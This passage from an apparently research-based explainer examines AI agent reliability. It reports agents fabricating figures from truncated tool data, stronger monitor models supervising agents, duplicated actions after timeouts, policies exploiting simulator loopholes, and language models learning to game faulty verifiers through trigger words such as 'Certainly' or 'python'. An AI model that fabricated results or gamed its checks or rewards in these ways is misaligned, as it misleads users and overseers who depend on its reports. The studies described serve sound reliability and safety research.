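Instructions to be honest do little when an agent treats a wrong answer as correct. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never to state a value that no tool had returned. Fabrication fell from 17.3 to 13.7 per cent overall, and from 15 to 6 per cent when the system denied access to a file, but it rose from 38 to 40 per cent when data was truncated. From the agent's point of view, reporting 32,000 would have followed the instructions, since the figure came from rows that a tool had returned.

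Telling an agent to look for errors doesn't always help. Kraishan told two Claude models to check after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. They noticed 59.6 per cent of the wrong values, compared with 60.6 per cent without the instruction. With the broken calculator, though, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 46 to 81 per cent when Sun and colleagues told it that the tool could be wrong and asked it to verify the result. Kraishan suggests that the instruction has less effect in the middle of a long task than when a model has a single result to judge. GPT-3.5 could also do the sums itself, while Kraishan's agents often had nothing comparable to check against.

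An agent that can make further queries may be able to test a suspicious count. Dip and colleagues told agents to check that the records meeting a condition and those failing it added up to the total. The GPT-5.6 models then gave wrong counts in only 4.5 per cent of runs with a fault. But when the catalogue was working properly, they answered 20 per cent of questions correctly, down from 92 per cent, so most of the improvement seems to have come from refusing to answer.

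Telling the agent that a result is suspect may not be enough either. In another experiment, a program ran the check and attached a warning to any count that failed it. The open-weight models still gave wrong answers in 70 per cent of runs with a fault, compared with 74 per cent without a warning. The warning did lower their stated confidence from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40 per cent of the wrong answers mentioned it. Telling the models as well that they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers to 18 per cent on average, although individual models ranged from 0 to 59 per cent. With the warning alone, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in 11 per cent of runs. Much of the problem for the other models was therefore that they tended not to leave a question unanswered. Withholding the suspect count from them altogether worked far better than a warning.

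Kaynar and colleagues tried having a second, stronger model, the Monitor, supervise the agent. Once an error message has appeared, the Monitor reviews each of the agent's steps and can instruct it to change its approach. Before the agent submits its answer, a program checks whether the figures in the answer appear in any tool reply, and recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. If something doesn't match, the agent can revise the answer once.

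Across all faults, the Monitor raised correct answers from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent and reduced fabrication from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. Some of the gain may come from the advice of a more capable model, since the two weaker Llama agents improved the most. With truncated data, fabrication fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent. In 224 of those 324 runs the Monitor never acted, because no error message had appeared. The final check did not help in such cases either, because a program that recalculates the total from half the rows also gets 32,000.

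### Does reasoning help an agent notice?

The two main studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps. Kraishan compared three models trained to reason at length before they answer with ordinary versions from the same families. The reasoning models were 9.3 percentage points less likely to treat a faulty reply as a problem and 10.4 points more likely to change their next action, but there was no clear difference in how often they recovered. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out any reasoning before each action, fabrication rose for every model and every type of fault. It rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent overall, and from 38 to 52 per cent with truncated data.

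Both findings could be true, because the comparisons differ. Kraishan's ordinary models could reason in writing and were told to work step by step. His result therefore reflects the effect of additional reasoning, along with any other differences between two separately trained models. Kaynar and colleagues compared the same models with some written reasoning and with none. A little reasoning may be enough to catch the errors that reasoning can catch.

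The studies also measured different things. Kraishan counted an agent as noticing a fault only if it said so, so a reasoning model that recognised a bad reply and did something else without mentioning it would count as having missed the fault. The higher rate of changed actions is consistent with this happening but doesn't prove it. The 9.3-point difference covers all four faults he tested, three of which came with an error message, so it doesn't measure how well reasoning models detect silent ones. The difference was 16.6 points for the Qwen models but only 4.0 for DeepSeek, where it could easily be chance.

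Kaynar and colleagues found that their agents gave correct final answers equally often with and without written reasoning. Without it, the agents fabricated more, and honest failures fell by a corresponding amount, from 37 to 29 per cent. Reasoning seems to have helped the agents recognise that they did not have an answer, without helping them find one.

When GPT-3.5 was given the broken calculator, asking it to reason step by step doubled its accuracy on the arithmetic problems from 23 to 46 per cent. When the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's result, step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 79 to 70 per cent but raised GPT-4's from 92 to 96 per cent. Sun and colleagues found that most of the mistakes after step-by-step reasoning were rejections of correct results, made because the model had miscopied the problem.

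Kaynar and colleagues provide stronger evidence than Kraishan, since they changed only the written reasoning and scored the answers that users would receive. An agent should be allowed to reason about a tool's reply before using it. Even with written reasoning, though, their agents fabricated an answer in more than a third of the runs with truncated data. Kraishan's results are also a reason not to assume that the reasoning version of a model will be better at noticing bad replies.

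### When the action worked and the tool reports failure

A tool can also report failure when the action succeeded. Suppose an agent tells a server to send a customer a welcome message. The server sends it, but the connection times out before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees an error, tries again, and the customer gets two messages. If the request were a payment, the customer would pay twice.

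*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested agents on two simulated office tasks with faults of this kind. Agents instructed to retry without checking duplicated an action in 20 to 76 per cent of runs, depending on the task and how common the faults were. When software first checked whether the action had already taken effect, duplicates occurred in 0 to 20 per cent. Each figure comes from only 25 runs of one small model, and the study does not measure how often agents choose to retry without checking.

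Repeating calls it does not trust gives an agent only limited protection, because a second call can repeat a real action. Dip and colleagues tested a program that sent every tool call twice and used the second reply. It worked well against silent faults that disappeared after the first call, but it also repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run.

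## What happens when a simulator differs from reality?

An agent can try an action in a simulator first when repeating the real action could send a second payment or damage a robot. Engineers write some simulators by hand from the laws of physics. Others, called *learned simulators* or world models, are neural networks trained on recordings to predict what happens next. An agent can use a simulator to compare plans before it acts, or to train a policy over millions of simulated attempts. In both cases, the agent keeps the plan or policy that scores highest in the simulator, which favours good candidates but also those that the simulator overrates.

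### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose ten policies are equally good, and a simulator scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero. No individual score is biased, but the largest of the ten errors averages about 1.54 standard deviations, so the policy with the highest score appears that much better than it is, on average. With 100 policies, the figure is about 2.5 standard deviations.

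The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimiser's curse* in 2006. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same effect in robot training and call it *simulation optimisation bias*. Let θ stand for a policy and ξ for physical quantities such as masses and friction, whose true values the engineers don't know exactly. J(θ, ξ) is the reward that the policy earns in a world with those quantities, and J(θ) is its average over all the values they might take. A simulator can try only n sets of values, so it gives the policy the score

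Ĵ<sub>n</sub>(θ) = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> J(θ, ξ<sub>i</sub>).

For any policy fixed in advance, this score is right on average. The simulation optimisation bias is

b = E[max<sub>θ</sub> Ĵ<sub>n</sub>(θ)] − max<sub>θ</sub> J(θ),

which is the average of the highest simulated score minus the true value of the best policy. Jensen's inequality, applied to the maximum, shows that b cannot be negative. In every set of simulations, the highest score is at least as high as the score of the truly best policy. That policy's score averages out to its true value, so the highest score must average at least as much. The bias is zero only if the truly best policy always has the highest score or ties for it.

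Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a person in a catapult on either Mars or Venus, who must set the spring for the lowest possible shot without knowing which planet it is. With 30 simulated planets, the best setting's simulated shot was about 0.9 metres lower, on average, than any setting could really achieve. The bias shrinks as the number of simulated planets grows.

A high score does not by itself make the agent's choice a bad one. The gap between what the simulator promises and what the chosen policy delivers has two parts:

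average disappointment = b + (max<sub>θ</sub> J(θ) − average true value of the chosen policy).

The part in brackets is a real loss, because a better policy was available. With ten equally good policies, the agent's owner expects too much and the disappointment is 1.54, but the loss is zero because no other choice would have turned out better.

A simulator can make an agent's choices much worse if its errors are bigger on unusual actions than on familiar ones. Suppose the agent picks the plan with the highest simulated score. A familiar plan is worth 0, and the simulator scores it exactly. Unusual plans are each worth −2, and the simulator's errors on them average zero with a standard deviation of 2. A single unusual plan outscores the familiar one 16 per cent of the time. With ten unusual plans, at least one outscores it 82 per cent of the time, and the agent's choice is worth −1.64 on average.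 With 100, the agent almost always picks a bad plan. If the standard deviation were only 0.5, the agent would hardly ever pick a bad plan, even with 100 to choose from. A wider search therefore makes the agent's choice worse when errors are large, whereas extra attempts at a pass-or-fail test eventually stop helping. An agent that would otherwise have used the familiar plan would do better without the simulator.

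Learned simulators tend to have these errors because they are most accurate in situations like those in their training data. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a model can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial event that a policy learns to cause repeatedly.

### A game in which the monsters stopped shooting

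In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy entirely inside a learned copy of a video game. The original game is a scenario from a version of *Doom* for AI research, in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute).

A player that acted at random produced 10,000 recordings of the game. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next picture's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The second network then replaced the real game while an evolutionary search adjusted the policy's 1,088 parameters.

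In early experiments, the policy learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Moving this way has no such effect in the real game. The policy could also read the network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes the policy as optimising against "the quirks of a neural network".

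The network predicts a range of possible next moments, and a temperature setting controls how randomly the simulator chooses among them. Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and tested each in 100 rounds of the real game. The figures after ± show how much the scores varied.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
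| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the policy got a nearly perfect score in the learned game but did about as badly as random play in the real one. With so little randomness, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the player did. Any policy would have survived, so the simulator was a verifier that accepted everything, and the search did not favor policies that dodged.

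Raising the temperature made the learned game more random, so the monsters' shots and the paths of their fireballs were less predictable than in the real game. The policy trained at a temperature of 1.15 scored higher in the real game than in the learned one, and its average real score beat the 820 of the best entry on a public leaderboard. At 1.30, the learned game became too hard, and the policy trained in it scored lower in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature only by testing the policies in the real game.

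### Robots that slid along walls

Physics simulators written by hand can contain loopholes too. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested one called Habitat, which researchers had used for a 2019 navigation contest. They scanned a room with cardboard obstacles, built a copy of it in Habitat, and ran nine navigation models in both places. Across 810 runs, half of them on a real robot, the correlation between the models' success rates in simulation and in reality was only 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

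This is partly because all but one of the models succeeded nearly every time in simulation, which left little difference to compare. A second measure also accounts for route length, and ranges from 0 for always failing to 1 for always taking the shortest path. On this measure the correlation between simulation and reality was 0.60, but 9 of the 36 pairs of models changed order between the two.

Kadian and colleagues traced much of the problem to collisions. When a simulated robot hit an obstacle, it slid along the surface, whereas the real robot stopped. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line between its start and end, even if that line went through a wall. Models learned to take shortcuts by sliding, and some of their routes were measured as shorter than the shortest possible path.

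The researchers then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and different amounts of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination had no sliding and no random error. It raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.844 and the correlation for route length to 0.875, and only five pairs of models still changed order between simulation and reality. These figures are probably a little high, because choosing the best of 22 settings on the same nine models is a case of the optimiser's curse. But selection is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because the improvement is so large and the reason for it is so clear.

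Kadian and colleagues write that policies which rely on sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, but their results for this room are milder. The three models trained with sliding averaged 0.77 on the route measure in simulation and 0.61 on the robot. The six trained without it averaged 0.63 and 0.55. The scores of the models trained with sliding dropped more on the robot, but were still higher there than those of the other six. Those six had also trained with random movement errors, which the three had not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding.

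### A recording without a single fall

Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined the Robotic World Model, a published learned simulator for the four-legged robot ANYmal D that looked accurate in the usual tests. It predicts the next reading of the robot's body from the last 32 readings and the commands sent to the joints, and does this 50 times per simulated second. Its developers released a trained copy and a 200-second recording of simulated walking.

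Singh rebuilt the simulator, trained new copies of it on the recording and trained walking policies inside those copies. He then tested the policies in a separate physics simulator he had built by hand. The developers' walking policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes there, so the test was not too hard for a competent policy.

Three of the rebuilt simulators accurately predicted held-out parts of the recording. Policies trained in these simulators fell in at most 0.2 per cent of simulated episodes, but in all 80 episodes of the physics test. A policy trained in the developers' released copy earned a lower simulated reward (2.1, compared with 3.8 to 5.1) but fell in only 10 per cent of its physics episodes.

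Part of the simulator has to predict whether an episode is about to end in a fall, but the robot never falls in the recording. A network that has learned to always predict no fall therefore makes no errors in training or on the unseen parts of the recording. Like a vacuous pass in hardware verification, this perfect accuracy doesn't show that the network can predict falls. When Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the true readings from just before real falls, they predicted between 0 and 12 per cent of those falls.

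The network that predicts the robot's movements has a similar gap, since its training data includes no examples of a body tipping over. Singh also didn't penalize the policies he trained in these simulators for moving into situations unlike those in the recording. The states and commands of the failed policies were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the developers' policy.

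Small errors can also build up, because a simulator uses each prediction as the input for the next. Singh compared two ways of training a simulator. Copies trained to predict a single step from true readings were about 10 per cent more accurate one step ahead than copies trained to predict from their own earlier predictions. But after 368 steps, or 7.4 seconds, the single-step copies' errors were five times as large, so a developer who checked only one step ahead would have chosen the worse simulator.

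Training on more varied data did not solve the problem. Singh generated 6 million more steps in his physics simulator, a fifth of them with heavy random movement, and trained new simulators on them. One of these predicted the physics better than the released copy at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. But the developers' policy, which walks well in the physics test, fell in 39 per cent of episodes in this new simulator and in none in the released copy. The policies Singh trained in simulators built from scratch on the new data didn't walk. He attributes part of this to his own mistakes in scaling the data and to too little training, so the experiment doesn't show that varied data are useless.

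He also made 18 slightly adjusted versions of the released copy to match his physics simulator. All 18 predicted more accurately both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk. Running the developers' policy inside each version was a better predictor than short-range accuracy of whether that version would produce a policy that could walk. That test requires a policy that already works, and it may mostly measure how much a version differs from the original.

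Singh worked alone, tested nothing on a real robot, and had time for only short training runs. Even policies from the released copy fell in about 37 per cent of episodes in a later test. Still, the total failure of the policies from the rebuilt simulators is hard to dismiss, because their simulated scores did not predict it.

### When the simulator fails a sound policy

A simulator can also make correct actions look like a failure. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, found this fault in RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. In one episode, a policy called LingBot-VA put a can into a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out of the basket and the benchmark recorded a failure.

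The fault was in PhysX, the program that calculates the physics. To check whether two objects touch, PhysX measures distances using small triangles, and it treats a triangle below a fixed size as having no area. Some pieces of the basket's thin wall fell below that size. Although the can wasn't touching the wall, PhysX then calculated that it was about two centimetres inside and pushed the two apart in one step.

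LingBot-VA failed 44 times on five tasks that involve thin-walled containers, and 40 of those failures included such an ejection. Zhou and colleagues replayed the recorded actions with a limit on how fast PhysX could push the object away, and 21 of the 40 failures became successes. The fault had also sometimes helped the policy, since an ejected can may land back in the basket. Of 19 successes that included an ejection, 10 became failures in the replay. The success rate on the five tasks rose from 83.1 to 87.3 per cent.

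A replay cannot show how the policy would have reacted to the different outcome, so the researchers also corrected the size threshold and ran new episodes. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100, compared with 89 before the repair, and none included an ejection. On 39 other tasks it succeeded 719 times out of 780, compared with 721 before, so the repair had not made everything easier. Unlike the original, the repaired simulator also ranked five models in the same order as tests on a real robot.

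The fault also affected the choice of test cases. RoboTwin scores a policy only on starting layouts where a scripted demonstration succeeds, and the script has access to the exact position of every object. On the can task, the demonstration had failed on 22 layouts, and 16 of those failures included an ejection. With the limit on the pushing speed, the demonstration succeeded on 13 of those 22 layouts.

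Faults like this are much rarer in some other benchmarks. MuJoCo, another physics program, separates overlapping objects more gradually, and the researchers found ejections in only 2 of 400 episodes of one benchmark that uses it and 5 of 300 episodes of another. A person has to check the episodes that their automatic detector flags, because on two of the benchmarks fewer than a third of those episodes contained a real fault.

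### Training for a simulator that is partly wrong

Engineers can vary the simulator during training so that a policy can't depend on one exact version of it. Muratore and colleagues tested this method, called *domain randomisation*, on two real machines. One tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre, and the other moves a cart to balance a pole. Policies trained with a single set of physical values solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. Policies trained with varied masses, friction and other quantities worked in most cases.

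The researchers also wanted to know when a policy had been trained on enough variation. Their method trains a candidate policy on one set of simulated worlds and several rival policies on other sets, then runs the candidate in the rivals' worlds. If the rivals do much better there, the candidate has adapted too closely to its own worlds, and training starts again with more of them. Most of the computing time goes into rivals used only for this comparison, but it estimates how much performance the candidate could lose in a new world.

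That estimate applies only if the real world resembles the simulated ones. Randomisation helps only with errors that differ between versions of the simulator. If every version lets robots slide along walls, varying the robots' mass won't remove the loophole.

Another method is to make the agent pessimistic about unfamiliar situations. A developer trains several predictors and lowers the simulated reward wherever they disagree, assuming they will agree where they have enough data. The follow-up to the Robotic World Model does this with five predictors. Singh found that their disagreement helped identify the worst predictions, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the real error at 100 steps, but did not reliably show how large the errors were. The real result fell within one predicted standard deviation only 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for a well-calibrated estimate.

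The five predictors share most of their network, which limits how far they can disagree. Their disagreement is smaller than their prediction errors, and the gap grows with time. The disagreement would have to be 6.6 times as large to match the errors one step ahead and 31 times as large after 100 steps, so no single penalty is right for both.

A penalty that is too large causes a different failure. In one of Singh's simulators, the penalties the policy accumulated while upright exceeded the rewards for walking, so it learned to end each simulated episode at once. The average episode length fell from 228 steps to 1. When he rebuilt the simulator from the original recording with five predictors, one policy stood still and another fell in every episode.

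Dann and colleagues propose improving the simulator where a policy could exploit it, in place of making it accurate on average. They describe training as a game between a simulator M̂ and a policy π:

min<sub>M̂</sub> max<sub>π</sub> | V<sub>π</sub>(M) − V<sub>π</sub>(M̂) |.

A policy π has value V<sub>π</sub>(M) in the real world M and V<sub>π</sub>(M̂) in the simulator M̂. One side searches for the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its real value, and the other adjusts the simulator to close that gap. The simulator can leave out details that don't affect any policy's reward, such as static on a television in the background.

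Searching every policy for the largest gap between simulation and reality would be impractical. Dann and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to an ordinary training problem in which a policy earns reward for reaching places where the simulator's next prediction is wrong. Developers can then collect real data in those places and retrain the simulator. In experiments on control tasks, this reduced prediction errors in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in simulation came close to the best possible real performance.

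The method needs real data from the situations the simulator gets wrong. For a walking robot, that may mean collecting data from falls, which can damage the robot. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest a simpler version for difficult games, in which the agent repeatedly plays the real game, retrains the simulator on the new recordings and improves its policy in the simulator.

### Where simulation transfers well

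Singh notes that developers commonly train controllers for legged robots in physics simulators and then move them to hardware. For the ANYmal robot, they have narrowed the gap between simulation and reality by adding to the simulator a model of the motors learned from measurements. Kadian and colleagues cite drones that learned to avoid collisions entirely in simulation, and four-legged robots that walked on hardware after training with randomised physics.

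In most of these tasks, engineers understand the physics well and can measure or vary the uncertain quantities. A simulator that learns only from recordings has no physics equations to use when a policy does something the recordings don't show.

Simulators can also be good enough to compare policies when their absolute scores are wrong. On RoboDojo, another robot benchmark that Zhou and colleagues audited, eight models had low success rates in simulation, but the rank correlation with their results on a real robot was 0.81. Correcting for contact faults didn't change the correlation. Kadian and colleagues needed 40.5 hours to run the real tests of the navigation robots, while the corrected simulator gave closely matching results in less than a minute.

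## What does a model learn when its training rewards are wrong?

A policy trained in a faulty simulator can learn behaviour that scores well only in that simulator. Similarly, a language model trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses an automatic verifier's verdicts as rewards, can learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier passes. In experiments with wrong verdicts, some models only learned more slowly, while others lost skills they had at the start. The outcome depends largely on whether the verifier is equally likely to pass any wrong answer or more likely to pass one kind that the model can learn to produce.

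### What random errors do to one update

In each update, the training program subtracts the group's average from every answer's reward and reinforces the answers that scored above it. Suppose the verifier's errors are random, so that it accepts any right answer with probability t and any wrong one with probability f. Write r\* for the reward that a perfect verifier would give, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r for the actual reward. A right answer earns t on average and a wrong one earns f, so for both

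average of r = f + (t − f)r\* = f + Jr\*.

This relation appears in work by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, who use it to correct training when the error rates are known. The constant f raises every answer's expected reward equally, so it disappears when the program subtracts the group's average. If a share p of the answers is right, that average is f + Jp in a large group, and an answer's expected distance from it is

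f + Jr\* − (f + Jp) = J(r\* − p).

With a perfect verifier, an answer's reward differs from the average reward by r\* − p, where r\* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the share of answers the model gets right. Random verifier errors multiply this difference, on average, by J, which is the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. As long as J is positive, right answers still score above the average and wrong ones below it. For a model that is right 30 per cent of the time, a perfect verifier puts right answers 0.70 above the average and wrong ones 0.30 below it. A verifier that accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones has a J of 0.7, which shrinks those distances to 0.49 and 0.21.

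GRPO, the common training method, also divides by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards, which makes the gap between right and wrong answers J/σ. This changes the size of the update but not its direction. On the problem above, the gap falls from 2.18 with a perfect verifier to 1.42 with the faulty one, a loss of about a third. The loss is much larger on a problem that the model solves only 2 per cent of the time, because most passes are then false and widen the spread of the rewards. The gap there falls from 7.1 to 1.7. Random errors can therefore slow learning on hard problems far more than the drop in J alone would.

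### Slower learning or collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, followed this comparison through a whole training run. They treat the possible answers to a problem as a few recurring kinds, some right and some wrong. They assume that every right answer has the same chance of passing, that every wrong answer does too, and that each update is small. They also analyse each problem separately, as if training on one had no effect on the others. With one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, the share of right answers changes at the rate

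dp/dt = η(J/σ)[p(1 − p)]²,

where η sets the size of the updates. Only J can be negative, so its sign decides the outcome. If J is above zero, p rises towards 100 per cent, and random errors affect how long this takes but not where it ends. At zero the model drifts without learning, and below zero p falls towards nothing. The last factor in the formula is zero if the model never solves the problem, because there is then no right answer to reinforce.

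To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the test suites' verdicts. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 updates. Before training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
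| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change at zero is as sharp as the theory predicts. The claim that random errors don't affect the final result is still a prediction, because the models trained on noisy rewards had not caught up when the runs ended. Rad and colleagues say they cannot tell where the curves would have levelled off.

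The collapse also looks suspiciously large. The model gained two or three points with a J of 0.3, but lost nearly all its accuracy with a J of only −0.1. Rad and colleagues suspect that part of the fall came from answers that ran past the length limit. The training program scored these as failures, which added false rejections and pushed the real J below −0.1.

Of the two verifiers with a J of 0.3, the one that made only false passes did more harm than the one that made only false rejections. Rad and colleagues relate this to their formulas for the end of training, but those formulas favour the verifier that made only false passes. The gap J/σ offers a simpler explanation. For a problem that the model solves 12.8 per cent of the time, the gap is about 2.3 times as large under the verifier that made only false rejections, so the model should learn faster from it early on.

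Many developers also penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. In Rad and colleagues' theory, accuracy then settles where the effect of the reward balances the penalty. A smaller J weakens that effect, so the final accuracy is lower however long the training lasts.

In most other experiments with random errors, models also tolerated a lot of them. Gupta and Joshi, whose October 2026 synthesis covers 58 studies, describe one in which researchers reversed the verdicts on 40 per cent of the questions, giving a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5 to 72 per cent on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76 per cent without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent of the verdicts were reversed, even though J was higher, at 0.4. In another study, which used a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, random errors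 lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Evidently, a positive J does not guarantee good results within a realistic amount of training.

### Errors that depend on the answer

Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums of three to six decimal numbers, using the verifiers with built-in errors described earlier. A program could always calculate the true answer, so the researchers knew exactly when the verifier was wrong. Both models got about 20 per cent of the sums right before training. The table gives their accuracy on new sums after training.

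| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common mathematical notation | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 per cent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
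| Accepts anything that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors did limited damage, as Rad and colleagues would expect. The systematic false rejections also did limited damage, because the models learned to avoid the notation that the verifier rejected. In the three cases of systematic false passes, the models either stopped improving well below normal accuracy or lost the ability to do sums.

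The two trigger words had such different effects because each came with a different way of answering. With "Certainly", the model opened with that word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly every answer passed, so the rewards no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. With "python", the model wrote something that looked like a program and then made up its output, so training reinforced a way of answering that rarely produced the right number.

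Egashira and colleagues then trained OLMo on about 60 other triggers, each a three-word phrase. They measured how often the model used each phrase before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Training collapsed when a phrase was common and tended to appear in wrong answers. For example, "reason step by" appeared in 12.8 per cent of the initial answers, and the model ended up repeating its instructions without solving anything, with a final accuracy of 2 per cent. "Let me verify" was about as strongly associated with wrong answers but appeared in only 5.9 per cent of the initial answers. The model stopped using it and reached 89 per cent accuracy.

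A verifier's starting error rate predicted these results poorly. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, so it passed only those above the right answer or only those below it. This verifier initially made fewer false passes and so had a higher J, but the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that errors on one side teach a model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

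J can also be misleadingly low. Another verifier rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost all correct answers and its J was close to zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by adding repetitive English words, and it also improved.

All these errors were artificial, and the experiments covered only one kind of task, but the main pattern recurred in a 32-billion-parameter model and with other versions of the training method. It also depended on what the model already tended to write. A version of Qwen2.5 already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so that trigger had no effect on it.

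### A wrong answer that always passes

Suppose a verifier accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of ordinary wrong ones. One rare kind of wrong answer, which makes up 1 per cent of the wrong answers at the start, always passes. The false pass rate is then

0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 100% = 5.95%,

and J is about 0.84, better than in most of the settings that Rad and colleagues tested. But the rare wrong answer earns an average reward of 1, compared with 0.9 for a right answer. Whenever the model produces it, training reinforces it more strongly, on average, than a right answer.

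Suppose 30 per cent of the model's answers are right at the start. Each round of training multiplies the share of every kind of answer by e raised to the power of its average reward, then rescales the shares so they add up to 100 per cent. Rad and colleagues derive an update of this form for training that penalises large changes at each step. One round here stands for many real updates.

| Round | Right answers | Ordinary wrong answers | Wrong answers that always pass | Average reward | J |
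|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 69.3% | 0.7% | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 93.3% | 3.1% | 3.6% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 94.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 0.91 | −0.09 |
| 20 | 85.3% | 0.0% | 14.7% | 0.91 | −0.10 |
| 40 | 44.0% | 0.0% | 56.0% | 0.96 | −0.10 |
| 60 | 9.6% | 0.0% | 90.4% | 0.99 | −0.10 |

Training first removes the ordinary wrong answers, and accuracy rises to about 94 per cent. Almost all the wrong answers that remain are ones that always pass, so the false pass rate approaches 100 per cent and J becomes negative, although the verifier has not changed. From then on, accuracy falls while the average reward keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the training was going well.

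The theory is therefore compatible with the collapses. Rad and colleagues note that error rates can drift during training, and that their formula gives the direction of learning at each moment. A J measured before training can predict the outcome only if the model's mistakes remain as easy for the verifier to catch as they were at the start.

The example also shows that a wrong answer is dangerous when it passes more often than a right one. If the verifier accepted the wrong answer only half the time, right answers would earn more reward and the model would learn to give those instead. Egashira and colleagues saw something similar when they made the "python" trigger work only half the time. The models no longer exploited it, and training was almost normal. When the trigger worked 80 per cent of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse.

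In practice, a rare wrong answer may vanish before it spreads. At a share of 0.7 per cent, it would appear in only about one in 18 groups of eight answers. Under the update that Rad and colleagues derive for plain GRPO, how fast an answer grows also depends on how common it already is. With the figures above, right answers would at first grow faster than the bad answer, which would start to catch up only after nearly all the ordinary wrong answers had gone. This is consistent with what happened to "Let me verify", although in that case the verifier accepted all right answers, so the trigger could never receive a higher reward than they did.

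Giving a wrong answer the same reward as a right one can still be harmful if the wrong answer is common and easy to produce. In the "python" experiment, right answers also always passed, so writing "python" earned no more than a correct sum. But a model that writes "python" can get the reward on every problem without doing any arithmetic.

### How real verifiers err

Gupta and Joshi collected error rates for verifiers that developers use in training. The values of J in the table are calculated from those rates.

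| Verifier | Right answers refused | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that compares answers by fixed rules, on MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge, on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score answers, on artificially altered wrong answers | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In an audit of 226,000 answers that one such checker had rejected, 38.5 per cent were correct. On general science questions, these checkers recognised only 35 to 58 per cent of correct answers, compared with 86 to 93 per cent in mathematics. Language models acting as judges more often err by accepting wrong answers, although AceMath shows that a model can also be too strict.

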